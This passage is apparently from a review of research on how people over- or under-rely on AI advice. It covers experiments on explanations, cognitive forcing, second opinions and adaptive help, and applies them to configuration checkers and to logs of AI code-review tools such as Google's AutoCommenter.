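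Few people follow links, so another option is to put the evidence next to the advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build.

For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. This is more like handling a checker's finding than answering a quiz, because the person decides whether a verdict is good enough to act on. Everyone could click boxes beside the verdict to open two pieces of evidence. One group got no explanation beyond a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. A second group read why the system had reached its verdict, and a third read what had made it more or less certain.

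| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. People with an explanation read less of the evidence (last column), apparently using the explanation as a partial substitute, but judged the verdicts about as well as those who read more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which linked low trust to greater use of evidence, appears to report the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one.

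Warren and colleagues attribute the fairly low use of wrong verdicts to the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas an administrator would have to do it.

Putting evidence in view seems to get people to look at it. Nearly two-thirds of these participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than followed the chatbot's links. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and one of Warren's instructions to participants was to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable.

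Raw evidence can mislead people as well. In a small fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read retrieved passages were more confident in their wrong judgments than people who read explanations. Retrieved passages can also make people too suspicious, as they did in *To Believe or Not To Believe*.

### Length, wording and agreement

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, even though the extra words added little information. The researchers varied the length for 179 of the participants. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

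The researchers then calculated how likely a participant was to rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the expression of certainty, a difference too small to favour either. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but their ordinary explanations conveyed very little of it.

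Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it did not improve the answers they chose. When people rejected the model's choice on a multiple-choice question, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A user who doubts a configuration checker's finding is in a better position, because if the finding is a false alarm, the user only has to leave the setting alone. Doubt is less useful when the fault is real but the proposed repair is wrong, because the user then needs to know a better repair.

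People can also become more confident without deciding any better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. The explanation significantly raised their confidence, and its effect did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right. Participants saw the explanation after they had responded to the AI's answer, so it may have mostly reassured them about a decision they had made. Fok and Weld cite earlier studies in which explanations raised confidence without necessarily improving decisions.

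Agreement between several assessments can be just as reassuring. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI system gave a verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Half also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. Independently of that, half saw written explanations.

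Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points among those who saw all three. The overall gain was statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had planned. All of the gain came from people following correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), but that difference may be due to chance.

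An explanation that makes people follow advice more often will improve their decisions if the advice is usually right. Here right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the net gain was

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = 2.9 points

If the small fall in overriding was real, the same changes would have cancelled each other out with an AI that was right a third of the time. They would have done harm in the earlier example, where Ciri checked files that mostly had no errors and only 14% of its findings were right.

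The separate verdicts had a clearer downside. They raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. Nearly all of this happened when the photographs and the technical details supported the same conclusion. In those cases, showing the two verdicts lowered the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%.

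Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. For agreement, *r* was therefore exactly 1, but people still treated agreement as evidence that the AI was right. Disagreement was equally uninformative, and showing it had no effect. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not independent. A security report that lists three tools as supporting one finding could mislead readers in the same way if the tools share a rule, or if a language model has only repeated what a scanner reported.

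### What the averages leave out

Two meta-analyses have pooled experiments to test whether explanations help. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found nine usable articles. These provided 11 comparisons, covering 999 observations, between people given AI advice alone and people given AI advice with explanations. Explanations improved performance by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

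In the used-car experiment, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.07 there would be less than one point. The results behind the average also vary widely, and Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 (considerable harm) to 0.74 (considerable benefit). Their category of explained advice is broad enough to include displays that gave only a level of confidence.

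*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made the same comparison with three times as many articles and 7,706 participants. The added gain from explanations was again small. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even this small average may be too high. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the most influential features, gave similar cases or described what would have changed the answer.

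Both meta-analyses measure performance, so neither can show whether explanations reduce over-reliance. We would expect a small positive average if explanations mostly persuade people to follow the AI and most of the AI systems are fairly accurate. We would also expect one if a few explanations are informative and many are useless.

Haag found no difference between explanation formats, but that doesn't mean all explanations are equally good. A list of influential features can expose a mistake in one task and hide it in another, just as a highlight can expose a mistake in a maze and hide one in a beer review. Sorting explanations by format combines these opposite effects.

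The user's trust in the system may matter as much as the format of the explanation. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing explanations only when the user's trust was low reduced under-reliance. Showing them every time brought no similar improvement and made people less accurate on a diagnosis task. The researchers suspect that constant explanations exposed people to many misleading ones. A checker that explains every finding in a long report could have the same problem, but it would need a way to estimate trust before it could show explanations selectively.

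### Which explanations might help with a configuration

The value of *r* for a checker's finding depends on what the explanation includes about the particular setting. Suppose that 10% of findings are wrong and that the checker flags an account for having no MFA. Nearly all findings, right or wrong, cite a genuine rule, so the citation has an *r* of about 1 and leaves the chance of a false alarm at 10%. Now suppose that the explanation also gives the account's name and stated purpose, and that these suggest a deliberate exemption in 60% of false alarms and 5% of right findings (both figures are invented). If they suggest an exemption, *r* is 12 and the chance of a false alarm rises from 10% to 57%. If they don't, *r* is 0.42 and the chance falls to about 4%.

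| What the administrator sees | *r* | Chance that the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A citation of a genuine rule | 1 | 10% |
| A name and purpose that suggest a deliberate exemption | 12 | 57% |
| A name and purpose that suggest nothing of the kind | 0.42 | 4% |

The name and purpose also help when a finding is right, because an ordinary name and purpose are a modest reason to accept it. A longer rationale, a second tool with the same rule or a confident tone might change the administrator's estimate of the chance, but the true chance would still be 10%.

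This is why the benefit of links in the chatbot experiment probably doesn't extend to links to a guideline. Those links led to pages where people could find the answer, such as Brazil's population, whereas a guideline can confirm only the rule. A link to the account's sign-in history or to the ticket that requested the exemption would be more like the chatbot's links. Even then, many people might not click, and in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, false alarms misled most of the students even though a reference was one click away. Showing the relevant lines beside the finding seems likely to work better than a link, though no experiment described here compared the two directly.

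An explanation could also include the case against the finding, for example by saying that the rule normally exempts emergency accounts. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues highlighted words favouring both the AI's answer and the opposite one, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. The second version made people agree with low-confidence advice less often, but neither version significantly improved their accuracy. People need to recognise which side of the argument applies, and crowdworkers reading about beer have no special knowledge to help them do so.

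An administrator does have such knowledge, which is the biggest difference between these experiments and a configuration check. Informative details should therefore help authors more than they helped participants, and empty rationales should persuade authors less, except when the author never understood the setting or doesn't want to believe the finding. The experiments can't show the net effect because no participant was defending their own work.

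The safest prediction for configuration checking seems to be that explanations without facts about the case won't reduce over-reliance. Highlighted words, written arguments, extra length and agreeing verdicts all failed to reduce it on most of the tasks where researchers tried them. The evidence that case facts will reduce it is weaker. It comes from mazes where errors were guaranteed to be visible, links that answered the question, and contradictions that researchers did not assign at random.

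These experiments also had no equivalent of a missed problem, since every participant received an answer to every question. The closest measure is how often participants wrote a follow-up question. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 71% of those who saw a right answer alone wrote one, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation and 13% when it came with both an explanation and links. For wrong answers, adding just an explanation reduced the share from 65% to 28%. An administrator who finds a report equally satisfying may close it without asking which settings the checker never examined.

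## Experiments that make the user decide or reason first

Explanations don't help users who don't examine them, so researchers have also changed when and how systems give advice. Some experiments delay the advice, some first ask for the user's own answer or reasons, and some replace the recommendation with questions or objections. None of them used a checker that compares a configuration with a guideline, so this evidence is also indirect. But several of the systems responded to a judgement the user had already made, as a checker does.

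### Three ways to hold back a suggestion

Cognitive forcing came from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove. Its explanation for each suggested replacement gave the reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity in flavour.

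Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to go through one of three forcing steps:

- *on demand*, which hid the suggestion until the participant clicked a button;
- *update*, in which participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer;
- *wait*, which displayed a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to remove, participants chose as follows:

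| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. It helped less with the whole decision, which included the replacement. There, people followed 26% of wrong suggestions with forcing and 30% without, a difference that may be due to chance. The three steps also did about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to think deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

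Over all the questions, right and wrong suggestions together, forcing made almost no difference. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. If forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. One suggestion in four was wrong, so the success rate on right suggestions works out at roughly

(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% without forcing

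(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67% with forcing

These are estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that people also rejected some good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The evidence is mostly a correlation: participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could mean careful checking is unpleasant, or that people check a system less when they like it. The differences between the groups were modest. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but no more mentally demanding. They also trusted and preferred these designs slightly less, though those differences may be due to chance.

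To see who benefited, the researchers also used a short questionnaire to measure *need for cognition*, the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient to remove, forcing raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among those with a low one. On the whole decision, the high group improved from 2% to 11%, while the low group's change from 3% to 6% may be chance. Forcing steps can make people stop, but those who dislike effortful thinking may still do less of it afterward.

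### Comments on the user's own reasoning

A forcing step changes when the advice appears but doesn't adapt the advice to the user's thinking. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, built an assistant that comments on the user's own plan, which is close to critiquing. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to build a portfolio for a fictional cautious client from 31 exchange-traded funds (bundles of shares that trade like a single share). Participants then revised the portfolio twice, once with each of two GPT-4o assistants.

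One assistant recommended funds to buy or sell. The other required users to write a plan with reasons, then returned their text with its comments inserted in bold, such as a note that two of the chosen funds overlapped. The researchers told this second assistant to avoid recommending particular funds.

| | Comments on the user's plan | Direct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task (mean) | 17.5 min | 8.6 min |
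| Felt confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Preferred this assistant | 10 people | 11 people |

People using the commenting assistant spent nearly half their time writing the plan. Of the trades they then made, 23% were not in that plan, so the comments may have changed some minds. With the other assistant, 45% of trades came directly from its recommendations.

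Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the large drop from confidence to satisfaction when people received direct recommendations could be a form of over-reliance. This inference is weak because the study had 21 participants and used invented share prices. A portfolio also has no single right answer, so the study can't measure how often people accepted bad advice.

In the interviews, some participants found the comments easier to verify because they concerned reasoning the participants had just written down. But those who had worked out their plans thoroughly said the comments helped them little, and some admitted sticking to their plans. One recalled "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Participants who were still deciding found the comments more helpful. A checker that runs only on a finished configuration may therefore comment when the user is least willing to listen, which would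 increase under-reliance on correct findings.

Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, analysed people's reasons with a statistical model. Participants predicted whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price, ticked the features that supported their prediction, such as kitchen quality or living area, and rated their confidence. The model, which the researchers had trained on past sales, then estimated the probability of the user's prediction from the ticked features alone. It repeated the calculation with one feature added:

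change = *P*(user's prediction | ticked features and feature *j*) − *P*(user's prediction | ticked features)

In a made-up example, someone predicts a high price because of the living area, and the model gives that prediction a probability of 60%. If adding the age of the house lowers the probability to 45%, the person may have overlooked a reason to doubt the prediction. The system flagged any change of more than 4 percentage points in either direction. It also looked for features the person had ticked that weakened the prediction, and for the strongest case for a different price.

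For each problem, users first estimated how adding or removing a feature would change their confidence. They then saw the model's estimate, followed by a figure from past sales of houses with the same features. They could revise their prediction after each type of problem, but the system never showed them the model's prediction.

The experiment had 402 participants in four groups. One group had no help, one received ordinary recommendations with explanations, one saw evidence for and against each price category, and one used the critical-thinking system. Everyone made a prediction before receiving any help. The model's predictions were correct for 80% of the houses.

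| | Recommendation | Critical-thinking system |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the model when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Final answer differed from the model when it was right | 20% | 28% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it | 41% | 24% |

Over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, and people with the system were no more accurate than any other group.

The fall in over-reliance is also hard to interpret, because people can't follow a prediction they haven't seen. The 54% includes anyone who reached the same wrong answer independently, and some of the fall may have come from hiding the prediction. Hiding it probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because people who saw evidence for and against each price didn't see the prediction either, yet they switched to it in 39% of the cases where they had initially disagreed.

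Users rated the system's mental demand at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for recommendations, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer said they would have preferred a direct recommendation. Some complained of too much information, and others said the system made them doubt their own answers. Over-reliance fell clearly only among people who knew something about property markets, had a degree or described themselves as very familiar with AI. An administrator checking policies is more like these people than like a novice. But Tian and colleagues compared subgroups on five characteristics, some subgroups were small, and familiarity was self-reported.

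### Analysts, devil's advocates and second opinions

An AI system can also argue about the options instead of picking one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 people to sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People were right about 80% of the time alone. They gave an answer, received help from an AI that was right either 90% or 65% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The AI had one of three roles:

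- a recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it;
- an analyst highlighted words for and against every category, and marked the two likeliest;
- a devil's advocate highlighted words against the person's own answer and marked an alternative, even when the model agreed with the person.

With the 90% model, people were most accurate when it simply recommended an answer. With the 65% model, average accuracy was highest with the analyst, although only its advantage over the devil's advocate was statistically clear. People over-relied on the 65% model less with the analyst or the devil's advocate than with the recommender. But the devil's advocate also made people reject more correct answers, and they were reluctant to keep using it regardless of the model's accuracy.

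Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the model was also wrong, including answers that people had reached before seeing any help. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how often people followed the model, but it does include cases in which the person and the model agreed on a mistake. The devil's advocate was the only role that always challenged such agreement. A checker that worked this way would flag every setting, so in the example of the twenty settings it would catch the fault that the ordinary checker missed but also raise 14 false alarms.

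A second opinion challenges the AI's advice only when the two disagree. In Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), *Does More Advice Help?*, participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive, with advice from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Unlike participants in the experiments on roles, they saw this advice immediately, without first recording their own answer. In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, some also saw another crowdworker's judgement. The researchers chose crowdworkers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

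Even second opinions that usually agreed with the AI lowered acceptance of its wrong answers by about 12 percentage points and raised rejection of its right answers by about 6. Both effects were larger when the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy didn't change significantly. When the two opinions conflicted, people were less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they seem to have treated the conflict as a general warning rather than working out which opinion was better.

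A second experiment, with 516 people, found much the same effects when participants believed that the second opinion came from another AI model. In two of its four groups with second opinions, people were less accurate than those who saw only one opinion. Similarly, if an administrator runs two checkers and only one reports a fault, the disagreement might keep the administrator from changing a sound setting, or it might lead them to dismiss a correct finding.

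Lu and colleagues then let 336 people decide whether to ask for a second opinion. Only about a third of those with the option ever did. The 31 who asked and whose peers usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and they didn't reject significantly more right answers. This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but these 31 people chose to ask, and matching on traits such as age and education may not have removed every difference between the groups. Across everyone who had the option, under-reliance clearly rose, while the fall in over-reliance may have been due to chance.

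### When the extra step is worth its cost

An intervention that makes people reject more advice of both kinds can still improve their decisions if enough of the advice is wrong. Let *w* be the share of wrong advice, *gain* the improvement in accuracy when the advice is wrong, and *loss* the fall in accuracy when it is right. Accuracy rises if

*w* × *gain* > (1 − *w*) × *loss*

that is, if *w* is greater than *loss* / (*gain* + *loss*). Three of the experiments give enough figures for a rough comparison:

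| Intervention | Gain | Loss | Share of advice that must be wrong | Share that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing step, choosing the ingredient | 19 points | about 5 points | 21% | 25% |
| Second opinion that usually agrees with the AI | 12 points | 6 points | 34% | 25% |
| Critical-thinking system instead of a recommendation | at most 13 points | 8 points | at least 38% | 20% |

(The gain in the last row is a maximum because a person who rejects one wrong price category may choose another wrong one.)

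If 10% of a checker's findings are wrong, all three interventions would reduce the number of correct decisions, assuming that the gains and losses carry over. That is a big assumption, since an author with relevant knowledge might reject fewer correct findings than these participants did. The calculation also treats acting on a wrong finding and leaving a fault in place as equally bad. For the interventions to do more good than harm at that error rate, the first mistake would have to be about 2.4 times as damaging as the second for the forcing step, 4.6 times for the second opinion and at least 5.6 times for the critical-thinking system. A wrong change that could lock every administrator out is probably that damaging, but acting on a wrong low-severity finding about a naming convention is not.

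The added time is easier to estimate. A 30-second wait on each of seven findings adds three and a half minutes, but on seventy it adds 35 minutes, and people may spend the wait reading their email. How much the extra work annoys people depends more on who they are. The investors were almost evenly split between preferring to write out their plans and preferring to receive recommendations, even though writing took about twice as long. Participants in the house-price study preferred recommendations by more than three to one. People who care about a decision and know the subject may resent extra work less, but the investors were also a small group recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts.

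### Help that adapts to the user

If an extra step helps only sometimes, a system could use it only then. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated their trust in the AI.

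Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their mistakes. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Supporting explanations at such moments reduced under-reliance. When trust was above 8 out of 10, the researchers instead gave one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23%, without a matching rise in under-reliance. Showing them every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse than with no counter-explanations.

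On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced their errors of reliance, even without any added information. Supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, which may have contributed to their benefit. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" before the advice made no useful difference.

This would be difficult to apply to a checker. Participants rated their trust after every problem, and the researchers couldn't predict the ratings well from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which gave them a reason to adjust their trust, but an administrator who accepts a finding may not learn for months, or ever, whether it was right.

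A system can also learn from data which kind of help to give. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave 142 people randomly varied kinds of help with choosing exercise for fictional patients. They then applied reinforcement learning, a method for learning which actions lead to the best results, to these records. This let them estimate which kind of help worked best in each situation, taking into account the person's need for cognition and the AI's uncertainty. Harvard's engineering school describes the options as ranging from a full recommendation to a partial explanation or no answer.

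In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made better decisions with support optimised for accuracy than with fixed support that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. Support optimised for teaching people the task produced more learning than the accuracy version only in the smaller experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. The accuracy results are good evidence that one form of help doesn't suit everyone, but they don't show whether over-reliance fell.

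The system's records also showed that people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for help when it was available only on request. An explanation behind a "show details" link may therefore not reach the people least likely to examine a finding without it.

Copying this approach in a checker could also mislead users, who may assume that a setting is sound if the checker withholds an uncertain finding about it. When an AI withholds an uncertain recommendation, the person still knows there is a question to answer. It would be safer for a checker to report the finding and withhold only the proposed change.

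### Whether making the configuration counts as deciding first

The experiments don't support assuming that a checker gets the benefit of cognitive forcing just because the administrator writes the policies before it comments on them. Everyone in the house-price study had already made a prediction, and those who then saw a conflicting recommendation still switched to it 41% of the time. The doctors had already made a diagnosis, but they still accepted a quarter of the wrong recommendations when their trust was high. Deciding first may well have prevented some mistakes in both studies, but neither had a group that saw the advice without deciding first, so they can't show how many.

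Those participants had also answered exactly the same question as the AI, usually moments earlier, which an administrator may not have done. An administrator who exempted the office network from MFA years ago was trying to make sign-in convenient, and may never have asked whether the exemption was still safe. A colleague who inherited the policy hasn't decided anything about it. Even a careful author leaves many settings at their defaults, and first considers one of them when the checker flags it.

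Users also need to decide separately whether a setting is a fault and whether the proposed change is the right repair. When a checker shows the finding and the change together beside an "apply" button, the user can accept the repair without having judged the fault. To get the benefit of having users decide first, a checker would have to present each important finding in stages. It could show an exempted account with its last sign-in and prompt the user to say what the exemption is for. After the user answers, it could cite the rule and prompt them to decide whether the exemption should stay, and only then propose a change.

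The critical-thinking system is the closest to this that researchers have tested, because its users estimated the effect of each possible correction before seeing the model's estimate. But it also hid the model's prediction, analysed the user's reasons and supplied figures from past sales, so the experiment can't show how much the order of the steps mattered. An experiment on a checker could isolate the effect of the order by giving everyone the same findings, explanations and proposed changes, but asking half of the users to judge each setting before seeing them.

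If the checker asks only about settings it has flagged, users will soon learn that a question means a suspected fault, and they will have no more reason than before to look at the other settings. Asking about a few unflagged settings as well would help with both problems. In the example of the twenty settings, the checker flagged seven and missed one fault among the other thirteen. Asking the administrator about three of those thirteen, chosen at random, would include the faulty one 23% of the time.

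## Records of checkers in daily use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set the tasks. Organisations that run checkers log how people respond to real findings, often about their own work and over many months. These logs are direct evidence about checkers, but they usually record only whether a user accepted a finding, not whether the finding was right. None of the deployments described here gave explanations to a random half of users, so their logs can't isolate the effect of explanations.

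The fullest records come from code review, in which programmers submit a change to a shared program for comment, revise it and then merge it. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the submitted change is called a "pull request". Checkers now post comments alongside human reviewers.

### Google's AutoCommenter

Google has style guides for 15 programming languages and, for some of them, hundreds of pages of further advice. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a checker that compares code with this advice. Google released it in stages between July 2022 and October 2023. The system is now old, and its model could process only about 200 lines of code at a time.

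The model was trained on past comments in which human reviewers linked to a best-practice page. Given a file, it outputs a location in the code, a link to the practice that the code violates and a confidence score. The system adds a short summary of the linked page instead of an explanation written by the model, so everyone who violates the same practice gets the same text. As with CISA's baseline, the link shows only that the rule exists.

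To avoid losing programmers' trust, Google at first had AutoCommenter post only comments with a confidence score above 0.98. The team then checked several hundred predictions by hand and found that about 80% of those the threshold had suppressed were correct. They switched to a separate threshold for each practice, because the model gave some practices higher scores than others regardless of whether its predictions were correct.

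A second filter removed comments on lines that the author hadn't changed, since programmers seldom act on those. Such comments would otherwise have made up 80% of the total. With the filter, AutoCommenter commented on only 1.3% of changed files, which rose to 3.9% after the team changed how the model generated its predictions. A programmer who sees no comments can't tell whether the model found nothing or the system removed its comments.

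The first large release, to about 3,000 volunteers, exposed an outdated rule within days. Python 3.9 had changed where programs should import certain type names from, and Google had updated its advice in early 2022, but many of the training comments were older than that. Retraining the model would have taken too long, so the team suppressed the bad comments with filters that matched particular code patterns. Some volunteers caught the mistake and complained, but we can't tell from their complaints how many others had already changed correct code to follow the old advice.

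Programmers could give each comment a thumbs up or down, and reviewers could also click "Please fix". Of the comments that received any feedback, the share with positive feedback, which the team called the *useful ratio*, levelled off at about 54%. In April 2023, 15 developers from other teams rated about 370 of the same comments without seeing the original feedback, and judged 60% of them useful.

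The raters often complained about the summaries, which software had extracted from the best-practice pages and which were sometimes missing. Many summaries did not explain how the practice related to the code, even when the code did violate it. Some links led to a section with several guidelines, or to a full page of dense text, so an author might not know which guideline they had broken. This is some of the most direct evidence that a general rationale can leave users unable to understand a correct finding, let alone recognise a wrong one.

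Other complaints were about the findings themselves. Google discourages adding flags (configurable options) to shared libraries, but some libraries are designed around them, and the model didn't distinguish these from other libraries. It also recommended one C++ function in places where a similar one was the right choice. Some comments were correct but not worth making, such as one about a missing full stop.

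The team removed 17 practices that had produced unhelpful comments. Recalculated without them, the useful ratio rose from 54% to 66% on the programmers' feedback and from 60% to 74% on the raters'. The first increase means that at least 18 of every 100 comments with feedback came from those 17 practices. The ratio rose because AutoCommenter stopped commenting on them, so any correct findings about them disappeared too. The team also removed five similar practices and rewrote the most frequently shown summaries by hand. Together, these changes brought the ratio to the 80% that Google wanted before a wider release, but the combined result doesn't show how much the rewritten summaries helped.

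In July 2023, Google turned AutoCommenter on for a random half of its developers. Vijayvergiya and colleagues detected no significant change in the total duration of reviews, active reviewing time or the number of rounds of comments. Developers coded slightly faster, perhaps because they looked things up less often. The trial didn't measure whether anyone accepted a wrong comment.

The team also estimated how often authors acted on comments by comparing 6,000 pairs of file versions, each made up of the version that drew the comment and the version the author finally merged. In 50% of pairs, the comment no longer appeared on the same lines. The researchers read 40 of these pairs and found that the author had directly fixed the issue in 80% of them, which gives an estimate of 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% of comments resolved. With a sample of only 40, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 33%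 to 45%. Even so, authors acted on far more comments than they rated. Only about 10% of comments in the review system and 2% of those in the code editor received any feedback, so the useful ratio covers a small and possibly unusual minority of comments.

### Comments by coding agents on open-source projects

More recent systems use large language models that write a new explanation for each comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three such systems in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Project members marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

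These rates don't rank the agents by accuracy. Copilot's resolved comments were spread over documentation, code structure and defects, while about 88% of the other two agents' resolved comments concerned defects, which may be harder to judge and fix. The age of the comments is unclear because the paper gives a cut-off of December 2023 for the pull requests, but its sample was limited to projects with activity after December 2024 so that all the agents could appear. The 2023 date is probably a misprint.

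To find out why comments stayed unresolved, the researchers read 470 discussions. They separated *core* developers, the most active 20% in each project, from the rest:

| What the reply showed | Core developers (284) | Other developers (186) | All (470) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer had accepted the comment | 19% | 32% | 24% |
| The design was intentional | 29% | 17% | 24% |
| The suggestion was incorrect | 11% | 19% | 14% |
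| Something else, such as a postponed change | 41% | 32% | 38% |

Nearly a quarter of these "unresolved" comments had succeeded, but the developers hadn't marked them as resolved. The most common reason the others were left unresolved was that the design was intentional (31%), followed by incorrect suggestions (19%). In one case, an agent flagged an alert for taking too long to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. The emergency break-glass account presents the same kind of problem, because a checker can flag it even though its configuration is intentional.

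Core developers were more likely to cite the design, presumably because they knew it better. A newcomer who doesn't know why the code looks odd might accept the same comment, and the log would record a success. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had a reply, so the replies cover a small part of the rejections.

Cynthia and colleagues then looked for features of a comment that predicted acceptance. They counted a comment as accepted if a person had resolved it or written that the problem was fixed. Developers accepted 75.5% of comments that came with a ready-made fix and 64.6% of the others. After adjustment for other features, a ready-made fix raised the odds of acceptance (accepted comments divided by unaccepted ones) by 62%. Longer comments were accepted slightly less often, but the difference was negligible overall. Unaccepted comments had a median of 405 characters and accepted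 ones 356.

A language model also sorted the explanations into seven types: a rule, an example, a scenario, a future implication, an opinion, the current issue, and the benefit of the change. Citing a rule raised the odds of acceptance by 14%, stating a benefit by 9%, and giving an example by 8%. These effects are small. If developers would otherwise accept 70% of comments, 14% higher odds would raise that to about 73%. For comments about defects, only stating a benefit had a clear positive effect.

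Comments with an explanation had 41% lower odds of acceptance than those without one, but this probably doesn't mean that explanations made people less likely to accept comments. Only 653 comments had no explanation, and 637 of those concerned matters such as documentation, layout and naming, where the fix is often obvious. The features in the model also predicted acceptance poorly. Given one accepted and one unaccepted comment, the model would identify the accepted one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

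None of this shows whether ready-made fixes or cited rules helped developers judge the comments. A ready-made fix makes a comment easier to accept but no easier to check. The data would look the same if such fixes raised acceptance of right and wrong comments equally.

### Two company deployments

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied a GPT-4 checker at Beko, a home-appliance manufacturer. Pull request authors had to label each of the checker's comments before completing a pull request. Of 1,408 labelled comments, they marked 73.8% "Resolved" and 21.3% "Won't fix", a label for comments that were faulty or impossible to implement. The share marked "Resolved" ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another. The researchers acknowledge that these labels may be unreliable, because someone in a hurry could click "Resolved" without changing anything.

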